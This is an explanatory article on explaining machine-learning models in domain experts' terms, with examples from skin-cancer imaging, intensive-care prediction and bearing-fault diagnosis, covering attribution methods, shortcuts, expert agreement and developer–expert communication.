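# Explaining AI models in the terms of domain experts: how developers and experts assess a model together

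## Why developers and domain experts describe the same model differently

Machine-learning models help doctors read medical images and help engineers decide when a machine needs repair. Developers and domain experts both have to judge whether such a model is good enough to use. Developers build, train or test the model, and they know its data and mathematics. Domain experts are specialists in the field where the model is used, such as dermatologists or maintenance engineers, and they know what its inputs and errors mean in practice. Because domain experts may not know any machine learning and most developers have never examined a patient, the two groups may describe the same model in almost entirely different words.

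An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. It may be a coloured map over a photograph, a ranked list of numbers or a sentence. The research field that produces such accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI.

### From pixels to a score

Basal cell carcinoma is the most common skin cancer. Its aggressive subtypes need more drastic surgery, and doctors currently need a biopsy to tell which subtype a patient has. In *Deep Learning for Biopsy-Free Subtyping of Basal Cell Carcinoma from Dermatoscopic Images*, Papadopoulos, Episkopou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify the aggressive tumours from one photograph taken through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier.

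Software first pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 512 by 512 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of about 786,000 numbers. The model divides the square into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers. Twenty-four successive layers then update each patch's list using information from the other patches. About 300 million adjustable values, called parameters, determine how the layers combine this information. Training set these parameters in three stages, first on everyday photographs, then on a public archive of skin images, and finally on images of tumours from a clinic in Thessaloniki. The model outputs a single score for "aggressive", and none of its parameters is labelled with a term such as "vessel" or "pigment".

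A developer can describe this model by its area under the curve (AUC) of 0.784, which means that it scores a random aggressive tumour higher than a random less aggressive one about 78% of the time. To turn scores into decisions, Papadopoulos and colleagues chose a threshold at which the model correctly identifies 70% of the less aggressive tumours, and at that threshold it also identifies 70% of the aggressive ones. In their collection of 270 aggressive tumours and 1,001 others, this means about 81 missed aggressive tumours and 300 false alarms.

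A dermatologist will want to know which 81, and what they look like. Dermatoscopy has terms for describing this, such as those for pigment networks, globules and patterns of vessels, and they carry diagnostic information. In an earlier study that Papadopoulos and colleagues cite, 30 human readers attempted the same task on other images. After they were taught the visual criteria for each subtype, they caught 56.4% of aggressive tumours, up from 42.3%, with little change in false alarms.

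Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of such criteria for melanoma in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Thick branched lines, grey patterns, or black dots at the edge of a lesion point towards melanoma. A single pattern in a single colour points towards a nevus, the ordinary mole. A dermatologist can check a statement in these terms by looking at the skin again, but nobody can check the 700th number in the list of numbers for one image patch that way.

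In this field, a concept is a property that experts have a name for. Examples include "atypical pigment network" and, for engineers who maintain rotating machinery, "outer-race bearing defect."

### What a heatmap and a Shapley value report

Most explanations of skin-cancer models use images rather than concepts familiar to dermatologists. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) found 26 papers that offered explanations, of which 17 used images and only eight used text built on such concepts. The image explanations are mostly attributions, which score each input (a pixel, a laboratory value) by its influence on the output.

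Grad-CAM, the most common technique in that review, produces a heatmap whose bright areas mark the parts of the picture that raised the model's score for a class. It suits convolutional networks, a type of image model that contains a set of internal maps, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on malaria diagnosis, explains that Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the class score is to each map, adds up the maps weighted by those sensitivities, and discards negative values.

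A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the model's output, but not why. Chanda and colleagues describe a heatmap that highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model responded to it. If a ruler lies in the same corner, the dermatologist cannot tell whether the model responded to the ruler or the feature. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, add that some properties, such as an image's overall brightness, have no specific location. Even when a heatmap highlights a single object, it doesn't show whether the object's colour, texture or shape made the difference.

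For inputs that already have names, such as age or blood pressure, developers often use Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (2026) defines the value of an input as its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other inputs:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\bigr]$$

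Here N is the set of all n inputs, and f with the subscript S is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, with the missing ones averaged over a background set of cases. For example, an invented model has two inputs, age and tumour site. Its predicted risk is 0.20 with neither input, 0.30 with age alone, 0.40 with site alone, and 0.60 with both. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. Site's value, calculated the same way, is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the risk with both inputs and the risk with neither.

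A doctor may still not know what to do with this tidy explanation. A value of 0.15 for age describes how the model's output moved, not the medical significance of age. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) uses "quasi-explanation" for accounts in terms foreign to the domain, such as weights (coefficients), distances and hidden layers. Its clearest example is a simple linear model whose inputs are a length and a weight in kilograms. Switching the length from decimetres to metres reverses which input appears more important from the coefficients, although the data have not changed.

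An expert may still doubt a model that is described in familiar words. Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that a doctor is sure that high blood pressure matters for the heart but much less sure which number counts as high. An expert can also understand every term in a rule and see no reason why it should hold. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call such a model explainable but not yet explained. They call a model explained only when the expert accepts it based on both the test results and knowledge from outside the dataset.

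Explanations also differ in scope. Some account for a single output, and others describe the model's behaviour across a population. Chanda and colleagues argue that a doctor with a patient needs the first kind, because the doctor has to judge each suggestion separately, and that dataset-level explanations suit quality control. A developer and an expert who assess a model together need both kinds, and they can easily misunderstand each other if one is discussing a single patient and the other an average across many.

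### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it agrees with what the expert already believes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, warns against confusing the two and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, turn the distinction into two checks. In the first, someone covers the highlighted tissue and observes whether the output changes. In the second, a pathologist judges whether the highlighted tissue makes medical sense. A model can pass either check and fail the other. Pathologists are well placed to run the second check, but their approval is not evidence about the first.

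Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps show which features a model relies on. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the animal. In the second, it covered half of each, and in the third, no training picture had one. The networks from the first condition relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it no longer predicted the animal. But five common attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained without it. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained at least 45% of the variation in how much importance that area received, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The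 heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector.

This result is a reason to be careful when a heatmap highlights a ruler, although Grad-CAM was not among the five methods tested and the images showed cats and dogs rather than lesions. The heatmap may highlight the ruler only because rulers have sharp edges. Finding out whether a model uses the ruler requires adding or removing one and measuring how the score changes. Even these tests rest on assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness in language models as an open problem.

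### Shortcuts

The ruler is a standard example of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to the task. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, explains that rulers appear more often beside cancers because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. The tone of the healthy skin around a lesion can also be a shortcut if the examples of one diagnosis come mostly from lighter-skinned patients.

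Skin-lesion images contain many artefacts that could serve as such shortcuts. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, a public collection that researchers worldwide use to train skin-lesion models. They found ruler marks in 3,445 images, surgical ink in 621 and dark corners from the lens in 9,187. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) inserted single artefacts into images and compared the scores before and after. Ink, rulers and patches changed the classifiers' scores most. Janizek and colleagues tested a newer type of model that takes both images and text. When they drew blue and purple marks on pictures of plain skin, the probability of "malignant" rose in three of the four combinations of skin type and prompt tested.

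Neither group could easily have understood that last result alone. A developer can establish that purple marks raise the score, but only someone who knows the clinic would recognise them as pen marks that a dermatologist made before a biopsy, and so as a sign that another doctor was already suspicious.

### What the two sides would have to agree on

A developer and a domain expert share an understanding of a model when they agree on what it relies on, where it is weak, and which future cases it will probably get wrong. If a melanoma model treats a ruler in a photograph as a sign of cancer, both should be able to say so in words they understand the same way. Both should also recognize that the model is weak on melanomas photographed without a ruler, and predict that it may score a cancer too low in a new photograph from a practice that never uses rulers.

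People can have one of these without the others. A team may know from its test results that a model does badly on a certain group of patients but not know why. Two people may also agree and both be wrong, if they took their reasons from a plausible heatmap that doesn't reflect how the model works. Predicting failures is the most demanding part, because new cases can prove the prediction wrong.

### What developers in industry asked for

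An often-quoted statement of the demand for explanations in the expert's own terms comes from *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at Siemens. The researchers held 36 remote interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with people from Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. The interviewees included data scientists, machine-learning researchers, safety and certification engineers, service technicians, sales staff and managers. The interviewers used prepared hypotheses, including that explanations support communication with domain experts, and sorted the answers by stage of a model's life, from data collection to maintenance.

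The data scientists depended heavily on experts for choosing inputs and understanding a model's limits. Without access to experts, they could need months to build up the knowledge themselves. They thought explanations worked better than descriptive statistics in these conversations, provided the explanations used "the semantics familiar to the domain expert". For example, a model that works on raw sensor readings might need to be explained in terms of frequencies.

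Interviewees struggled to test models because they lacked realistic test environments and established procedures. They wanted domain experts to set the baseline, confirm whether a decision was right and define the cases worth testing. Some already used heatmaps and similar tools to trace errors, while others doubted that these methods could handle complex models and relied on performance figures. Explanations often did not help them decide whether a model was ready for deployment, which was the most important decision. Data scientists also disliked taking responsibility for models they could not test properly, and several interviewees saw explanations as a way to find weak points and ease some of that burden.

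Only one of the 36 interviewees was a domain expert, so the call for familiar semantics is mostly testimony from developers and their managers about what experts need. The paper's figures for its sample are also inconsistent. The text reports 19 data scientists, but the table lists 11 and gives 19 as the total for everyone in industrial automation. The text reports two safety engineers, while the table lists three. The table also gives the number of managers as seven, although the entries in that row add up to eight, which is the number needed to reach the total of 36. These discrepancies don't overturn the findings, but they rule out any claim about what share of data scientists held a particular view.

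Later interview studies have done little to correct this imbalance. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 people chosen for their experience with explainable language processing. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study at Daimler Truck, required participants to have worked on AI projects for at least two years. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) interviewed engineers and product owners at news organisations, and cites earlier work in which practitioners struggled to turn algorithmic outputs into explanations that people find meaningful. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) did ask its 20 interviewees whether they mainly used, built or oversaw AI systems, and for which tasks explanations mattered more. A Zurich intensive-care study is an exception because it involved both developers and clinicians.

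Research on manufacturing suggests that putting explanations in domain terms is not always enough. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), participants in the developer role rated a system's explanations higher and more consistently than those in the worker role, who sometimes struggled with unexplained domain terms. Evidently, not everyone who works in a field is equally familiar with its vocabulary. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a monitoring system that names maximum heart rate as a leading sign of fatigue. Any shift supervisor would understand heart rate, but the system's dashboard offers no way to get from the fatigue score to a change in the work schedule.

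Asking experts directly may not be enough either. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a hospital project in which the developers expected clinicians to say what explanations they needed. Several data scientists were surprised that the clinicians could not. Attempts to identify these needs before the clinicians had used the system yielded little, and the team learned what they were only by watching clinicians react to the system in use.

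## Agreeing on what an explanation should say

Before a team picks an explanation method, it needs to decide who will use the explanation, which question it should answer and which words it can use. Teams often start with the method instead. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, surveyed 43 users of such methods, and 46.5% said they chose a method partly because it was popular. Of those surveyed, 55.8% had domain experts from outside machine learning as their audience.

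### Purpose before method

*Questioning the AI* (2020) argues that an explanation can only suit a particular question, and offers a bank of questions that users ask about AI systems. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) turns this idea into a procedure in which designers first collect the users' questions, then consult a guide that matches each type of question to techniques that can answer it. For example, "Why is this patient's score high?" calls for an attribution. "What would have to be different for the score to be low?" calls for a counterfactual, an altered version of the input that changes the model's output. "How often is it wrong about patients like this one?" calls for test results. Designers and engineers use the same guide to reach agreement. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly recommends that the team decide who the explanation is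 for and what it should explain before deciding how to produce it.

Teams can collect these questions through interviews or surveys. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) cites an industrial case study in which interviews identified the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent, while surveys identified more needs in total but with more repetition. Neither method helps much if the two groups want different things from an explanation, as happened in a Zurich hospital.

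### The Zurich intensive-care study

*Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of a system that predicts whether a patient will develop delayed cerebral ischaemia within the next 48 hours. Patients who survive a burst artery in the brain that bleeds into the surrounding space may develop this complication days later, when part of the brain loses its blood supply.

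The system averages the scores of two models. One uses facts known at admission, such as age, diabetes and doctors' severity grades for the bleeding. The other uses laboratory results that change during the stay, such as creatinine and white-cell count. The developers trained both models on data from 143 patients, 48% of whom had the complication. The combined AUC was 0.747 ± 0.094.

At the start, 95 doctors and nurses answered a survey. They were keen to use the system, with an average intention of 6.37 on a seven-point scale. A focus group of three clinicians and three developers then discussed what explanations the system needed. A senior doctor in the group said staff had to see within minutes whether a high score made sense. After the developers drafted the design, the researchers completed 11 interviews. In seven of these, clinicians commented aloud on a prototype.

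The prototype displayed a combined risk of 0.8 and a bar chart of Shapley values for the facts known at admission. A heatmap below the risk curve had one row per laboratory result, coloured by how much that result raised or lowered the risk at each moment. The developers had added the Shapley values so that clinicians could follow what the model was doing. One senior doctor accepted the bar chart but said of the heatmap, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know what the staff had done on a past day when the risk was high, whether the patient had developed the complication, and whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull.

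Bienefeld and colleagues found three differences between developers and clinicians. Developers wanted the model to be interpretable, while clinicians wanted its results to be clinically plausible, meaning that they made sense for the particular patient. Developers treated the data as the most reliable source, but clinicians gave more weight to the patient in front of them. The model had no input for findings such as a patient no longer being able to move an arm, and one doctor asked for a place to enter them. Developers also hoped the model would discover unknown patterns, whereas clinicians said they would trust it only if it relied on established evidence.

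The last difference is the hardest to settle because both sides had a point. One doctor accepted the severity grades, whose link to the complication is well known, but suspected that the link to white blood cells was a coincidence. The suspicion was reasonable, because the model had chosen its inputs from 60 candidates using data from about 69 patients with the complication. Another doctor distrusted creatinine for the same reason, but added that if the model were right, they would have discovered a new biomarker. A team that accepts only plausible explanations would never find such a biomarker. Bienefeld and colleagues also cite a hospital that had to delay its early sepsis warnings until symptoms appeared, because clinicians didn't trust them before then.

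Clinicians might try to answer the mannitol question with a what-if tool, which lets them change an input and watch the score. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that such a tool could have misled them, because the model had learned only correlations. Suppose that patients with high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, developed the complication more often in the training data. If a doctor types in a lower creatinine value, the score falls, because the altered record resembles those of patients who did better. But treating the kidneys may not protect the brain, since both problems may come from a third cause that the treatment doesn't affect. The tool correctly shows what the model would output for a patient with lower creatinine, but a clinician would naturally read this as a prediction of what would happen if they lowered this patient's creatinine, which requires a model of cause and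 effect.

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians a list of feature scores, a counterfactual and a set of rules. One point from the interviews was that a change in the prediction doesn't always mean a change in reality. One participant also objected that a counterfactual describes a different patient. Most preferred the feature scores because they could take them in at a glance, but one found such a simple account of a complex decision "not believable".

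The Zurich findings come from one hospital and one system. The developers' side of the three differences is based on only four people: a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Once a team knows which questions to answer, it needs terms for the answers. It can ask the experts for them, borrow a list the profession already uses, or take them from a formal ontology.

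*Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians* (Schor, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) reports what 15 gynaecologists in the Netherlands and Britain wanted to know about an AI tool, using the example of a model that outlines ovarian cancer on CT scans. In a workshop, ten of them sorted 28 printed design recommendations from the research literature into groups and named the groups. They then arranged the groups on a wall by who needs the information, how much it matters and when it should arrive. Two of the four teams set aside 11 of the recommendations as less relevant or irrelevant, including advice to use metaphors. The participants cared more about why anyone should use the tool than about how it works, and they wanted to know the reasons before it reached the clinic. Their needs also varied within the specialty. One cancer specialist said that generalists needed a different level of information.

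This kind of co-design helps a team decide which topics to cover, for whom and when, but here it did not produce words for what the model detects in a scan. The participants were also discussing a model that no clinic used, and the hospital project described earlier suggests that clinicians discover many of their needs only once a system is running.

Diagnostic checklists, such as the melanoma criteria mentioned earlier, do supply such words. Forty experts held an internet consensus meeting on dermatoscopic terms in 2003. Reporting standards also fix the wording. In BI-RADS, the standard for breast imaging, a radiologist describes the margin of a mass with set terms such as "circumscribed" or "spiculated". But these lists go out of date. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, note that dermatologists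 have described several new features since 2003. A checklist also covers only what helps a doctor reach a diagnosis. It has no entry for a ruler, surgical ink or a dark corner, although a model may depend on any of them. A team can't describe a melanoma model's most serious shortcuts in checklist terms alone, so it has to add terms for how people take the photographs.

An ontology is a formal, machine-readable list of terms and the relations between them, for example that melanoma is a kind of skin cancer. Ontologies keep names consistent across databases, but *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) points out that work on them has concentrated on representing data rather than behaviour. The paper, which is about software in general, distinguishes a shared vocabulary from a shared interpretation. When Facebook added an angry-face button, everyone could name it, but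 users didn't know whether clicking it promoted a post or counted against it. Similarly, an ontology can place "atypical pigment network" correctly among other skin findings without specifying whether a particular photograph shows one, or what a model does when it detects one.

### Testing whether experts apply a term consistently

A team can test a term by having two experts label the same images independently. The share of images on which they agree is easy to calculate but flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

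$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that two experts examine 100 images for an atypical pigment network:

| | Expert B: yes | Expert B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Expert A: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 images, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each says yes to 40% of the images. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the images and no on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which gives a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which means the experts achieved about 58% of the possible improvement over chance. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate on the Landis and Koch scale, which *Dermoscopic‐Pathologic Correlates of Invasiveness and Nevus Visibility in Nevus‐Associated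 Melanoma* uses.

If the developers train a model to recognise the term using only expert A's labels, and it reproduces them perfectly, its output will still differ from B's labels on 20 of the 100 images. B will reject a quarter of the cases that it marks as an atypical network. The developers may report 100% accuracy while B finds the model often wrong, and both will be right by the labels they use. The team cannot tell from B's labels alone whether a disputed output is an error. It should therefore measure agreement between experts before it sets a target for the model, and keep the disputed images as a separate group instead of accepting one expert's answer.

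Experience can reduce disagreement between experts, but it does not remove it. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) note in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, a study of intensive-care data, that even highly experienced clinicians label the same cases inconsistently because of bias, differences in judgement and slips. In *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, six people looked for ten features in a newer type of skin image. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.06 to 0.68 and was higher among the three experienced readers than among the three novices for every feature.

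Agreement on established dermatological terms varies almost as widely. Rodríguez-Lomba and four other dermatologists labelled 200 images, about half of them melanomas, and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Agreement was highest for shiny white streaks, at 0.55. It was 0.42 for atypical pigment network, 0.18 for the more recently described blue-black pigmentation, and 0.05, barely above chance, for structureless brown areas. Simpler questions helped a little. Kappa for colour asymmetry was 0.46 when the dermatologists answered yes or no, and 0.35 when they counted the axes of asymmetry. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues recommend that checklists for non-experts include only structures that most dermatologists can easily identify. An explanation limited to those structures may leave out something the model relies on.

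Kappa can also mislead when a feature is very common. Suppose two experts both say yes on 90 of 100 images, both say no on two, and disagree on eight, with each saying yes to four of those. They agree 92% of the time, but their kappa is only 0.29 because chance alone would produce 89% agreement. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, a study of precancerous changes in the mouth, pathologists assessing hyperchromatism (unusually dark cell nuclei) agreed completely on 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.33. An earlier study of the same feature reported complete agreement on only 49% of cases, with a nearly identical kappa of 0.32. The newer study also reports Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to how common a feature is, which was 0.94 for the newer study and 0.32 for the earlier one. A team should look at the raw counts as well as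 kappa before it drops a term.

### When explanation methods conflict

Even with agreed terms, two methods may explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The data scientists called it a conflict when the methods selected different top features, ranked them differently or differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the output. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

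Krishna and colleagues then measured such conflicts across six methods and four datasets. One measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share two features score 0.4. For a model that classified news texts, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, two methods that score whole regions agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Since these were different pairs of methods, scoring regions rather than pixels may not be the only reason for the gap.

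Methods can conflict even when none of them is wrong. In the invented risk model used earlier to explain Shapley values, age has one effect on its own, another once the tumour site is known, and a third on average. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many conflicts to mathematical choices of this kind, which users rarely see, and cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) links this difference to the type of model.

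The developers had no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of these and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules such as choosing a favourite method, five had no answer, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

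Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian critical care about this problem. The model warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For one patient, one explanation method's main factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For another patient, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

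The clinicians were mostly unconcerned. They said an alert would send them to the patient anyway, and three remarked that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Those who preferred one explanation usually did so because it matched their own reasoning, much as the developers had followed their intuition. But three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and one senior doctor said information out of context was enough to make them less certain.

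That attitude makes sense at the bedside, where a clinician can examine the patient, but it is less helpful to a team that wants to know what the model relies on. Rahman and colleagues also used only cases in which the model was right, so they didn't learn how clinicians would handle conflicting explanations of a false alarm. And they interviewed clinicians about what they would do rather than observing them on a ward.

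Some researchers treat a conflict between explanations as a reason to investigate. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a tool that shows the results of several attribution methods beside rules extracted from the model, so that experts can find contradictions, judge which patterns are plausible and propose changes to the data or model. However, experts may choose the most plausible explanation rather than the most faithful one. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) says strong disagreement between methods should prompt further checks, but notes that methods can also agree and all be wrong.

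### How mixed teams talk about a model

Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, interviewed four members of an IBM team that builds models for other departments. The team taught its clients the basics of machine learning and learned about the clients' field from them. One developer showed the clients how the code identified what they called a "near match", but doubted that they understood how it combined the different elements into a single measure of closeness.

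Another team member spent two to three days on three slides about precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags). The clients understood the definitions but still couldn't relate them to their business. Worked examples from a problem the clients cared about seemed more promising. A shared document saved developers from answering the same questions repeatedly. Piorkowski and colleagues heard only the developers' side of these exchanges.

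*Are Metrics Enough?* (Suh, Appleby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with seven data scientists and six domain experts at a pharmaceutical company. The median data scientist mentioned performance metrics 11 times, and the median expert 3.5 times. The experts all wanted to know when a model might fail, and early enough to change their plans. One said many people in the audience at a presentation would be too embarrassed to admit they were lost. Data scientists kept definitions on spare slides in case anyone asked, which doesn't help people who are afraid to ask. Some experts had a better solution and sent the data scientists a document in advance with their terms, known outliers, expectations and concerns.

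From these interviews, Suh and colleagues drew up nine guidelines, such as comparing a new model with current practice, explaining outliers and stating weaknesses openly. About six months later, they tested the guidelines with four of the experts. Each expert first saw a conventional presentation of a model that predicted cars' fuel economy, then one on house prices that followed the guidelines. On a seven-point scale of helpfulness, the experts gave 6.75 to concrete examples of the new model doing worse than the old one, with reasons. Descriptions of the data scored 6.5, definitions 6.25 and an explicit invitation to ask questions 5.5. A chart of errors across groups of cases scored 7, but a bar chart of every individual error scored only 2.75. The test had only four participants, a fixed order and topics outside the experts' own fields, and the ratings measure how helpful the experts found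 the presentation, not whether they judged the models more accurately.

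## Restating inputs in the units an expert uses

A vibration sensor on a pump may take 12,000 readings a second. A model that detects worn bearings can work directly on these readings, but an attribution that scores each one is little help to a maintenance engineer, because engineers diagnose bearings from the frequencies in the vibration, not from single readings. Developers can therefore leave the model unchanged and restate its attributions in terms of frequency. This is the easiest way to explain a model in an expert's terms, since it requires no retraining or new labels.

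Changing an input's units can make an explanation misleading. In a linear model that Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe, switching from decimetres to metres changed which coefficient looked more important. Multiplying each coefficient by its input avoids the problem. If an object is 20 decimetres long and the coefficient is 0.5 per decimetre, length adds 10 to the score. In metres, the length is 2, the coefficient is 5, and length still adds 10. Developers can use the same method when they replace the inputs with a different set of variables.

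### From readings to frequencies

Let x be the list of readings and f(x) the model's score. The gradient g lists how quickly the score changes with each reading. One simple attribution method multiplies each reading by its entry in the gradient, so reading i has a relevance of x_i g_i.

A recording of finite length is also a sum of waves of different frequencies. Let z hold the amount of each wave, with one number for its cosine part and one for its sine part, and let the matrix W add the waves up to give the readings, so that x = Wz. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to z is Wᵀg. The total relevance of the frequencies is then

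$$\sum_k z_k\,(W^\top g)_k = z^\top W^\top g=(Wz)^\top g=\sum_i x_i\,g_i$$

which is the total relevance of the readings. The change of variables redistributes relevance without creating or losing any.

Suppose a recording has two readings, 3 and 1, made up of a constant level of 2 and an alternating part of 1 (2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1). If the gradient is 0.5 for the first reading and −0.5 for the second, their relevances are 1.5 and −0.5. The gradient is then 0 for the level and 1 for the alternating part, so their relevances are 0 and 1. Both pairs add up to 1, but only the second makes it obvious that the model's output depends on the alternating part and not on the level.

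*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) applies this to trained neural networks. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues place two fixed steps in front of the network, one that converts the readings to frequencies and one that converts them back. The second step undoes the first, so the network's output stays the same, but the attribution can stop at the frequencies in between. Their main version, DFT-LRP, combines the discrete Fourier transform with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that distributes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, according to how much each unit contributed. The conversion from frequencies to readings is one more layer. Most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation give a reading a relevance of the form x_i c_i, so the derivation above still holds with c in place of g.

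Developers have to recalculate Shapley values, which can't be converted this way. They replace frequencies instead of readings, rebuild the signal each time, and run the model on it. This is slow, but *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) offers a faster approximation for bearing and gearbox signals.

### Reading relevance at 108 Hz

In a typical bearing, the inner ring turns with the shaft, the outer ring stays still, and balls roll between them. Suppose there are nine balls, each with a diameter 0.2 times that of the circle through their centres (the pitch circle), and the shaft turns 30 times a second. With a contact angle of zero, the balls travel around the bearing at ½ × 30 × (1 − 0.2) = 12 turns a second. If the outer ring has a crack, nine balls each hit it 12 times a second, which makes 108 impacts. The inner ring overtakes the balls 30 − 12 = 18 times a second, so a crack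 there causes 9 × 18 = 162 impacts. In general, for n balls, shaft frequency f_r, ball diameter d, pitch diameter D and contact angle θ:

$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}f_r\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\theta\right),\qquad f_{\text{inner}}=\frac{n}{2}f_r\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\theta\right)$$

A bearing from Case Western Reserve University that researchers often use as a benchmark is almost identical. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists its defect frequencies at this speed as 107.55 and 162.45 Hz. These add up to nine times the shaft frequency, as they should for a bearing with nine balls, although a footnote in the paper gives the number of balls as 12.

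The engineer can compare an attribution with the frequencies these formulas give. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out that an attribution map has no theoretical reference value, so experts usually have to judge it by eye. Here, relevance at 108 Hz and its multiples, 216 and 324 Hz, suggests that the model is responding to outer-ring damage, while relevance at 162 Hz suggests inner-ring damage.

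Now suppose most of the relevance is at 50 Hz, the frequency of mains electricity in Europe. No defect in this bearing would produce that frequency. Perhaps all the faulty bearings were recorded on a test rig with a power cable next to the sensor, and the model learned to recognise the hum. The developer can filter out 50 Hz and check whether the score falls, and the engineer may remember that the cable was there. In North America the mains frequency is 60 Hz, twice the shaft frequency in this example, so relevance there could also come from a misaligned shaft. A new recording with the shaft at 29 Hz would help distinguish the two causes, because vibration from the shaft would move to 58 Hz and the hum would stay at 60 Hz.

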